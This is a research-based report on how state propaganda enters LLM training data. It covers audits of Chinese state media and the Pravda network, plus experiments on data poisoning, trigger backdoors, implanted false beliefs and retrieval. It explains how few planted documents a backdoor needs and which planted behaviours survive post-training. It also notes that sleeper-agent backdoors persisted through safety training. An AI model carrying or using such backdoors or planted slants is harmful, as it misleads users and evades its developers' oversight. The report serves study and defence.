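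A match also does not show why the text was there. The research assistants found that most matching pages shared only sections with the state article and were not reprints. Chinese officials and journalists use standard wording for sensitive subjects, so a school that described a party congress in the approved phrases could produce a match without being told to spread propaganda. The 24% figure is best read as a measure of how far official wording has spread through writing on a subject, not as evidence that the government planted a quarter of those pages.

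The count is also too low because it includes only the scripted articles that earlier research traced to central directives, and the state intervenes in the press in many other ways. As a check, Waight and colleagues also searched for 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the largest state news agency, and almost 90,000 transcripts from the main evening television news. These produced more matches than the scripted articles did, even on football and the weather, which state news organisations cover just as other news organisations do.

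### Testing commercial models for memorised phrases

Most companies do not let outsiders search their training data. Researchers can sometimes get around this by testing for memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training text almost word for word. Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to select the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of the Chinese web. They selected another 1,000 typical of ordinary web pages, then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared the model's continuation with the real ending.

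The researchers counted a phrase as memorised if the edit distance between the continuation and the original, scaled to the length of the text, was below 0.4. Edit distance is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. This threshold allows for different punctuation and a few wrong words.

The two Claude models and three GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and completed ordinary phrases at the same rate or lower. The main test was run in January 2025, and all five models are now old. Waight and colleagues repeated the test with the newest models available when they published in 2026, and report that the result held.

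Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result, although propaganda is full of clichés and a model might guess the endings of phrases it hadn't seen. The researchers estimated how predictable the phrases were and found the state phrases harder to predict on average than the common web phrases.

The test is good evidence that these models saw state-coordinated text in training, but it does not estimate how much. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mainly passages that occur many times, and the researchers chose phrases that were common in state media. The 10% figure is therefore not the share of Chinese state media that a model can reproduce. The test also cannot identify the source page of a phrase, which may have been on a government site, a newspaper's site or a blog.

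### Counting state media by web address

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched by web address instead of wording. They began with State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media by funding, ownership and editorial control. For each outlet, they used a language model to suggest a website and checked the suggestion by hand, which left 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb, the English training set, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. This yielded 118 million pages in 114 languages.

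The database defines "state media" broadly enough to include the BBC, which depends on public money but makes its own editorial decisions. Li and colleagues grouped the database's seven ratings into two, controlled and independent. By this measure, the controlled share of English state media rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

State media as a whole became a smaller part of the corpus over the same period, so multiplying the two sets of figures gives a clearer picture of how propaganda's share of the corpus changed.

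| English crawls | State media, share of all pages | Controlled part of state media | Controlled media, share of all pages | Independent state media, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled media made up a slightly larger share of the English web text in 2025 than in 2013, but less than half its 2017 share. The share from independent public broadcasters changed more, falling by about 95%.

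Li and colleagues trace most of the trend to two sudden shifts. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less, because publishers were blocking web crawlers. A broadcaster may have good reasons to block crawlers, but doing so gives governments that allow crawling a larger share of the remaining news.

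The figures depend on the labels too. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2014 counts as controlled even though the outlet was not rated controlled until 2025. Under these labels the United States has about 9.2 million controlled pages in English, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rose, from 33% to 82%, but it ended lower than with the 2025 labels.

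Counting state text by web address misses copies on other sites. Li and colleagues found that state media sites supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, while Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of those in CulturaX to state text. The corpora and the lists of state text differ, but much of the gap probably comes from copying, since most of the CulturaX matches were outside government and news domains. Li and colleagues measured what states publish under publicly identifiable names, which seldom includes covertly sponsored text.

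State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Controlled part of state media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
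| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Some pages outside the controlled part come from outlets the database does not rate, so not all of them are independent. Some of the Uyghur pages may come from Radio Free Asia rather than Chinese outlets. The American government funds Radio Free Asia, which also published in Uyghur during these years and counts as controlled under the 2025 labels.

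Speakers of Scottish Gaelic might be glad that a public broadcaster supplies so much of the text in their language, since a model would otherwise have even less to learn from. The same dependence is more worrying in Turkmen, because the government of Turkmenistan tolerates no independent press. In both languages, very few pages are enough to make up a large share of the text. The 17.8% of Uyghur text, for comparison, amounts to about 30,000 pages.

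### How repeated crawls multiply copies

The total of 118 million pages includes many copies of the same articles. Common Crawl often fetches a page again for a later release, and FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each release but not between releases. They chose this after finding that models performed worse when duplicates were removed across the whole collection. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy from each address, 58 million pages remained.

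Almost all of the reduction was in English, where 79 million pages became 21 million, so the average article had appeared in the corpus nearly four times. Pages in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million, probably because FineWeb-2 groups its text by language rather than crawl date. Li and colleagues also examined 3,000 articles with repeated addresses. The copies were identical in 59% of cases, and in the rest only the headers, footers or layout differed.

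The 58 million total is closer to what the outlets wrote, while the 118 million total is closer to what a model trained on all of FineWeb would process. The difference matters because models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

A publisher can gain extra copies of an article in training data by leaving it online at the same address and letting crawlers in. The copies stop accumulating if the publisher later puts the article behind a paywall or blocks the crawler. State outlets seldom need subscription income, so they have less reason to do either. How much they gain depends on whether the developer removes duplicates across crawl releases as well as within them, which the Olmo 3 team did and FineWeb's developers did not.

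### Small shares of the web and large shares of a subject

To influence what a model learns about one subject, a state needs a large share of the pages on that subject, but not a large share of the whole web. This topic share is s/(s + n), where s is the number of seeded pages on the subject and n is the number of independent ones.

Suppose two countries are arguing over a small river, and independent writers have published 2,000 pages about it. One of the governments arranges for another 6,000. That government's topic share is 6,000/8,000, or 75%, but its pages make up only 0.0003% of a crawl of two billion pages. Someone who checked only the second figure would conclude that the campaign was too small to matter.

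The topic share can change a great deal between publication and training, as the following cases show.

| Case | Seeded pages | Independent pages | Topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% |
| Half of the independent pages block the crawler | 6,000 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Four releases contain the seeded pages, one contains the others, and the developer keeps every copy | 24,000 | 2,000 | 92% |
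| The seeded pages are copies of 60 articles, and the developer removes duplicates | 60 | 2,000 | 3% |

In the last case, a campaign that had paid for 6,000 different texts would have kept its 75%.

A campaign needs s = nt/(1 − t) pages to make up a share t of all pages on a topic, where n is the number of independent pages. If there are 2,000 independent pages, 2,000 campaign pages make up half the total and 18,000 make up 90%. If there are two million, reaching 90% takes 18 million. Seeding therefore takes far fewer pages on obscure subjects than on famous ones. The Church Committee had a similar worry about books on China.

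Political subjects take up little of a training set. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled English documents from four pretraining collections and used language models to sort them by political leaning. On average, 5.4% leaned left or right. Neutral and centrist texts were grouped with recipes and product reviews, so the proportion of pages about politics must be somewhat higher. Even so, most of the two billion pages in a crawl do not counterbalance a campaign about a specific subject, such as a river, because they don't discuss it.

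The Chinese figures are the best real example of how much the share of state-coordinated wording can vary by subject. It appeared in 1.64% of all Chinese pages in CulturaX but in almost 24% of those containing one political keyword. No one has yet produced similar figures for a wide range of subjects. Li and colleagues did not compare state media only with other news, but acknowledge that doing so might make their shares of 0.2% to 0.6% more informative.

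### The Pravda network

The Chinese government wrote its scripted news for newspaper readers, and any effect on language models may be accidental. The Pravda network is the leading candidate for a campaign that targets the models. It is separate from the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper *Pravda*, whose name is Russian for "truth".

VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, published *Portal Kombat* on 12 February 2024, exposing a network of 193 sites that shared technical infrastructure. The oldest 147 dated from 2013 onwards and mostly carried local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 appeared after the Russian invasion of February 2022 and addressed Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities. The other five, with names such as pravda-fr and pravda-en, began publishing in June 2023 for readers in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the English-speaking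 countries.

The sites copied all their articles from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, Russian news agencies and announcements by local institutions, using software to translate the text where necessary. One article called the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column" because the software had translated her surname. The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

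VIGINUM found the network by following technical traces from the French site. The five newest sites had the same server address, and they shared a browser icon and a range of addresses with the 41 Ukrainian ones. These traces revealed undisclosed connections between sites, much as the American foundations' tax returns had revealed hidden links in 1967, but they did not show who was paying. VIGINUM inferred from translation errors and some untranslated Russian video titles that a Russian or at least Russian-speaking operator was involved.

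The exposure came less than eight months after the five Western sites began publishing, which is very quick by the standards of the Cold War campaigns, but it did not stop the network. A few weeks later, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which brings together fact-checkers and researchers, reported in *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) that the network had expanded significantly across the European Union. The operator of an automated network can register new addresses after being exposed, whereas the CIA had editors, trustees and a reputation to consider when newspapers exposed its magazines.

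### What is the network for?

Few people read the Pravda sites. In November 2023, the five newest averaged about 31,000 visits each, and the French one received only 10,700. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025) found even smaller audiences for some later sites. The one for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

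The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, thinks the sites may be meant mainly for software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text to influence language models. Its researchers point out that the sites have no search function and often fail to scroll, yet the same text appears at a great many addresses. They think an operator who wanted human readers would have fixed and advertised the pages. They add that the five Western sites date from 2023, just after ChatGPT made language models famous.

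They also offer two other explanations, and say all of them could be true at once. The first is saturation, which means publishing so much material that some of it reaches people indirectly, such as through a search result or a link on another site. The second relies on a finding from psychology that people are more inclined to believe a claim they have encountered before. Someone who sees the same story on a website, on Telegram and on X may mistake the three copies for independent sources.

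The network's output is certainly large, though the usual estimate of more than 3.6 million articles a year is rough. The researchers counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published over 48 hours and scaled up. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of those articles, but the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the American one, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. At that rate, that site would take about 17 days to publish as many articles as the total number of Uyghur-language state media pages that Li and colleagues found.

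The network's history suggests that grooming was not its original purpose. VIGINUM found that related sites were publishing copied news as early as 2013, long before ChatGPT existed. The operator may have adopted that goal later, but it would not have needed to change its method.

The attention to search engines also has more than one possible explanation. In October 2023 an investigator searched Google for the French words for "leader", "Palestine" and "trade union", and pravda-fr came first. The sites ranked well in narrow searches about current events, where they had little competition, but badly in general ones such as "France Ukraine". An operator would want those high rankings whether it was seeking human readers or hoping that chatbots would find the pages through retrieval.

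Poor design is weak evidence too. An operator may neglect human visitors because they do not matter to the plan, or because nobody checks the work. A contractor paid by the article would have good reason to publish millions of them and little reason to fix the scrolling. Mass copying is also an inefficient way to get text into training data, since many developers remove duplicates. Translating the articles into dozens of languages would work better, because a program that compares wording would treat each translation as a new text.

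Saturation has the most direct support, because links to the network's pages have turned up on sites that people read. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025, counted 1,907 links on Wikipedia, in 44 languages, to 162 of the network's sites. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worked on the count with CheckFirst, a Finnish company. Nearly half of the links were on Russian-language pages, 580 were on Ukrainian ones, and only 133 were on English ones.

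Many of the links support biographies and local chronologies, and the most popular site was crimea-news, one of the older local portals. A Wikipedia editor looking for the date of an appointment in Crimea might have used it without knowing what it was, so a link doesn't prove that the site persuaded anyone. At least one case looks more deliberate. VIGINUM found that a user added two pravda-fr articles as sources to a French Wikipedia article on a naval operation in the Red Sea, a day after the Wikipedia article was created. Both pravda-fr articles came from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

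Material from the Pravda network could enter training data through Wikipedia in two ways. Developers use Wikipedia's text heavily, so a claim that an editor takes from a Pravda site can enter a corpus as part of a Wikipedia page, where a search for Pravda addresses would miss it. Because Wikipedia is so prominent, its links to Pravda sites may also raise their rank with Common Crawl's crawler.

### Pravda, RT and others in Common Crawl

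DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) looked for several influence operations in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab's researchers think the crawler had begun to rank the site higher. The site's robots.txt file also points to a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to crawl. Many ordinary publishers do the same, so this does not establish what the operator intended.

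Forty thousand pages is about 0.002% of a two-billion-page release, but DFRLab writes that the material will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The pages' share of the text on those subjects could justify some concern, but DFRLab did not measure it. The war in Ukraine is one of the most heavily covered subjects of the decade, and 40,000 pages may be a small part of the English text about it. They could matter much more for a narrow claim that hardly anyone else has written about.

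Counts of Pravda pages also depend on the list of sites. *The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, a developer of language models, reports almost two million documents from 306 Pravda-related domains in the 2024 Common Crawl releases alone, excluding English. About a third were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Slovakia has a long-established daily newspaper called *Pravda*, and one of Ukraine's best-known news sites is *Ukrainska Pravda*, so the list may well include ordinary news sites. Brandizzi's analysis classed only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. The total is therefore a poor measure of the network's presence in the data.

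DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised any of the propaganda. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that has had no post-training and simply continues the text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and compared the model's continuation with the original. Most of the Pravda articles were too recent for this test because the model's training data ended in December 2023, so the researchers tried articles from older operations, with mixed results.

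| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on American "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without article text | No |
| Chinese state television press release that Glassbridge sites carried | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

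RT is a Russian state broadcaster that publishes under its own name, and its article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories. The 17 copies probably contributed a lot to the model's recall of the article. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation, and its site had far more pages in the archive, but each page may have had fewer copies. Meta may also have filtered the pages out. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

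In 2024, Google's threat analysts gave the name Glassbridge to a set of Chinese firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news outlets. Common Crawl failed to capture the sites' articles because the pages load them with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run such code. DFRLab's researchers opened several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them. The sites' builders presumably did not intend to hide the articles from the crawler.

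The same sites carry paid press releases in plain text, which the crawler can read. One release advertised a documentary by the English-language channel of Chinese state television for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, and the model reproduced the release almost verbatim. A completion test like this shows that a model has probably seen a text, but not where. PR Newswire, a commercial service whose announcements many websites reprint, also distributed the release, so the model may have learned it from somewhere with no link to Glassbridge.

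### From a crawl to a model

A page in Common Crawl is available for training, but this does not prove that any developer used it. The Olmo 3 team, for example, trained on little more than 1% of the web documents it started with. CulturaX and FineWeb, unlike the raw crawl, were already filtered, so the counts by Waight and Li and their colleagues are stronger evidence of likely use than DFRLab's count of Pravda pages. Even so, a company can filter FineWeb further or not use it at all.

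Memorisation tests can close part of this gap, but they cannot show that a text was absent from a model's training data. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage was almost certainly trained on it, but one that fails to may have been trained on it too, since models do not retain the exact wording of most of their training data. The nearly 10,000 Doppelgänger pages may therefore have been absent from Llama's training data, or present but never memorised. The Pravda pages have not yet been tested, because almost all of them entered the archive after Llama 3.1's data ended. Developers of newer models could search their own training sets for the Pravda network's web addresses in an afternoon, but outsiders cannot.

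## Controlled experiments: how much text changes a model

Audits can't show what state text does to a model, so researchers have also run controlled experiments. In one, 6,400 pieces of scripted Chinese news made a model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government. In another, 250 documents were enough to corrupt models of every size the researchers tried. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the experiments measured different effects.

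### Scripted news and Llama 2

Waight and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a real state campaign. They started with Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost none of the Chinese government's scripted news. The researchers then continued its pretraining in three separate copies, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

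- newspaper articles that the Publicity Department had scripted;
- newspaper articles that the department had not scripted, with similar lengths, years and broad topics;
- ordinary web pages of similar length from CulturaX, leaving out any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The unscripted articles serve as a comparison. The state controls all the newspapers, so any of their articles might make a model friendlier to the government. If scripted articles have a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar subjects, the scripting is probably part of the reason.

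The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They gave every version the same brief post-training, on 6,706 instructions with good answers, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. Then they asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to China.

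After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the further-trained model won almost 80% of these comparisons. It would have won about half if the extra text had made no difference. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

This win rate measures how often the answers changed, not how much. A model that added one favorable word to every answer could score 100%. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. Their examples show that some changes were substantial. After training on all 64,000 examples, the models answered "Is China an autocracy?" as follows.

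| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that fully reflects the people's will |

Other answers show a less clear pattern. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China were fair, the original model answered that they were, to a certain extent. The model trained on ordinary web pages answered that they were fair and falsely added that China had a multi-party electoral system. The model trained on unscripted news also answered that they were fair, but added that candidates needed government approval. The average over 144 questions is much better evidence than any single answer.

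Scripted news written in simplified Chinese changed answers most in that script, but it also affected answers in other languages. Among the other languages tested, answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese changed most, followed by Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became somewhat more favourable, while answers about countries other than China changed much less. A government that publishes only in its own language could therefore influence answers in others, though probably less strongly.

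The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that Meta had trained on far more text, and reached the same conclusions.

### Would a commercial model change as much?

The 80% figure may overstate what the same articles would do in a model trained from scratch. Llama 2 was originally trained on so little Chinese text that the added articles must have supplied most of what it learned in Chinese about Chinese politics. A commercial model would also learn from Chinese pages that criticise the government, and from many more that mention it only in passing. Even for the political keyword with the highest match rate in CulturaX, about three quarters of the pages did not match state-coordinated media.

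The order of training also matters, because later training can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The scripted articles came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, when they would have had the most influence. In an ordinary training run, similar articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The Llama 3.1 experiment has the same weakness, because its articles also came last.

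Post-training may also remove some of the effect. When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese, the gap between the original and further-trained models shrank. They used only a few thousand examples, and commercial developers do far more post-training.

The experiment could also understate the effect. It used at most 64,000 examples, while CulturaX contains more than three million matching pages. To save money, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. They describe their result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

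The difference between scripted and unscripted news is more trustworthy than the 80% figure. All three kinds of text were added to the same model last, before the same post-training, so those conditions cannot easily explain why one kind had a larger effect than another.

### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of order by scattering planted documents at random throughout the pretraining text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as they usually do in practice, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained three models for each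 combination.

The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish.

To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

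The backdoor counted as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, roughly the point at which a reader would notice the text had broken down. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

Larger models did not need more planted documents than smaller ones. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. At the smallest model's percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

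Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and varied the share of planted examples between 0.1% and 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, not on how much ordinary text came with them. The same held when they planted examples in the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, where raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

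The experiment does not show that 250 articles could change what a chatbot tells people about a war. It did not test political answers, or any answers to ordinary questions. The planted documents also had little or no competition, since hardly any other text contains the trigger phrase, which is what makes it useful to an attacker. An article about a war competes with millions of others, many of which contradict it.

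A backdoor would also be a poor tool for propaganda, because people who never type the trigger never see its effect. A government that wants to influence public opinion has to change the answers to questions people already ask. A backdoor is more useful for sabotage, and the finding is worrying in that case because it means a larger training set does not necessarily dilute a small attack.

Souly and colleagues write that they studied a narrow range of behaviours and that more complex ones might need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In the Pythia experiment, further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it.

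### Changing ordinary answers

A year earlier, a group that included some of the same researchers had tested a change that needs no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. In one version, the planted text favoured one side in each of 100 comparisons. Half were about products, such as whether HP or Epson makes better printers. The other half were factual, and the planted text always gave the wrong answer to these, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

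After post-training, the researchers asked new questions about the same comparisons and checked whether each model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. Models trained on planted text favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

This attack resembles propaganda more than the gibberish backdoor does, because it affects anyone who asks about the subject. But the question of which printer is better is much narrower than the question of whether a government deserves support. The planted text also resembled the test questions far more closely than a newspaper article would, which probably made it easier for the model to learn from.

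Zhang and colleagues also used a lot of planted text. Their 0.1% share was 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if they divided it evenly. They did not try smaller shares for this test, so the minimum needed could be much lower.

Not everything they planted survived post-training equally well.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
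| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, even when the planted share was only 0.001% |
| Revealing text the model was given in confidence | Yes | Survived |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent sign of it |
| Favouring one side of a comparison | No | Survived |

Post-training in this experiment included examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly countered one of the planted behaviours. It probably contained little about printers or the length of rivers. If that explains the difference, post-training removes what developers train against and leaves much of the rest. A developer who knows a model repeats a false story about American laboratories in Ukraine can train it not to, but a slant nobody has noticed is more likely to remain.

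That explanation is still tentative. The models had completed only about 5% of a full training run, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the models may not have been capable enough to learn the harmful behaviour properly. In earlier research on "sleeper agents", backdoors did survive safety training, but the researchers had added them after pretraining, using large amounts of planted text.

### Which false claims take hold?

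Some of the most detailed evidence comes from researchers who want to be able to change what a model treats as true, partly for safety tests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training. They trained it further on 40,000 machine-written documents that assumed one false claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims, in four groups that ranged from plausible to absurd.

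| Type of false claim | Example | Did it hold up when challenged? | Could researchers tell it from a true statement inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies | Mostly | No |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour | Mostly | In two of five cases |
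| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Yes |

Besides asking the models to repeat the false claims, the researchers gave them tasks in which the claims mattered. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The models usually applied the false claims, except the most absurd ones.

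The trained models also kept stating most of the claims when challenged directly. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles only slightly reduced its agreement with the claim. In another test, a second AI model argued against the claim over four turns, and the trained model often argued back. Longer reasoning also helped little. A different model, Qwen3-32B, noted that 350°F was the usual advice but still answered 450°F.

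Slocum and colleagues looked inside the models with probes, simple programs that try to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes while processing them. The probes caught the obvious falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, so a developer would have the most trouble detecting those, which are also the easiest to plant.

The plausible claims about recent events probably had an advantage because nothing in the earlier training data contradicted them. The probability a model assigned to a claim before the extra training predicted fairly well whether the training would work. If the same holds for pretraining, a state would find it easier to implant an unremarkable claim about a recent or obscure event than one that contradicts a large body of established text.

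*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports an experiment that continued models' pretraining with different shares of false text. Answers tended to flip suddenly rather than drift, and when all of the added text was false, a change appeared after only about 100,000 tokens. The false text shifted concrete, very common facts more than specialised ones, which suggests that established facts are not always harder to change. Part of the reason may be that the experiment measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and that probability has further to fall when a model starts out certain.

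Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a source's apparent authority mattered. They rewrote the documents to feature real, well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no difference in how well the model learned the claims. This may not hold in every setting, since earlier research they cite suggests that models can learn to give more weight to reliable-looking documents.

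If it does hold for pretraining, hiding a text's source, which is the purpose of grey propaganda, matters less for influencing a model than for influencing people. A state might still hide its role to get a text past a blocklist or persuade other sites to copy it.

Such models may not really "believe" anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may give a different answer in another context. The inverse-cube model, for example, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text. For someone asking a chatbot about a border dispute, the answer matters more than whether the model believes it, but this inconsistency means a single test question can miss a planted claim.

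These experiments also don't show how well planted claims survive post-training, because Llama 3.3 had already been post-trained when the claims were planted. Slocum and colleagues didn't try to implant political attitudes either, and they leave value judgements and large systems of connected beliefs to future work. A government that wants a model to praise its leader is trying to change a value judgement, so the Llama 2 experiment is more relevant to that aim, despite its weaknesses.

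### Influence through retrieval

Models seem to hold claims from their prompt, such as those in retrieved articles, less firmly than claims they learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues put their false claims in the prompt, models used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports that models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact withstood repeated objections better than models given their facts in the prompt.

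Users may therefore find it easier to argue a chatbot out of a claim it retrieved than one it learned in training, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

Li and colleagues tested retrieval with real state media. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. A question about Crimea, for instance, would appear in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Before a model answered, the system searched for articles close in meaning to the question.

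The researchers varied what the system could search. In some tests it could search only media from the state associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In others it searched media from every country that claimed the territory. The researchers also compared articles in the countries' own languages with the English-language articles that governments publish mainly for foreigners.

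One measure compares agreement with Wikipedia across languages. If answers in the language of the country that controls a territory agree with Wikipedia 80% of the time, and answers in the other claimants' languages 40% of the time, the relative gap is (80 − 40)/40, or 100%. When the system retrieved only one state's English-language articles, the gap rose above 100% for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Articles in the countries' own languages had a smaller effect.

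This might be because governments write more forcefully for foreigners, or because models rely more readily on English text. Li and colleagues think both may be true but did not separate them.

Searching the media of all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the gap. A system that must use state media would therefore do better to draw on media from several rival states than from one. That is harder in a language such as Turkmen, where one government supplies most of the news.

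Retrieval from state media also lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, and raised it in only 2. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss of factual accuracy, which is reasonable when Wikipedia correctly records who controls a territory. Agreement with Wikipedia is a weaker measure of accuracy when the dispute is over who *should* control it. Retrieving Wikipedia articles usually raised agreement with Wikipedia, as expected.

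The four models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better. Li and colleagues leave testing newer models to later work.

A retrieval system gives the model only the documents that rank highest for a question, so one well-placed article could be enough to influence the answer if nothing better exists on the subject. A thousand more may have no effect if they all rank below the documents the system uses.

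### Number against proportion

The 250-document result and the idea of topic share apply to different kinds of text, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 250-document result suggests that the number of planted texts matters, rather than their share of the training data. The idea of topic share suggests that a campaign has to make up a large proportion of the writing on a subject.

Suppose that a fraction t of the texts that raise a question give answer A, and the rest give answer B. If a model gives answer A the probability p, its average loss in pretraining is

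L(p) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives t/p = (1 − t)/(1 − p), so the loss is smallest when p = t. An ideal model that could not otherwise tell the texts apart would therefore give each answer as often as it appears in the texts.

For a trigger phrase that appears only in planted documents, t is close to 1 however large the rest of the training set is, so the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. For a disputed question, t is roughly the campaign's share of the pages on that topic. If a campaign plants 250 pages about a small river and there are 2,000 independent ones, t is about 11%. If it plants 250 pages about a major war and there are two million independent ones, t is about 0.01%.

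Real models are more complicated than this. They predict an answer from the rest of the document, so training on text in the style of a ministry may mainly teach them how ministries write. Post-training then changes which of the learned answers a user sees. The sudden flips in *Layer of Truth* also suggest that answers do not change smoothly with the proportion.

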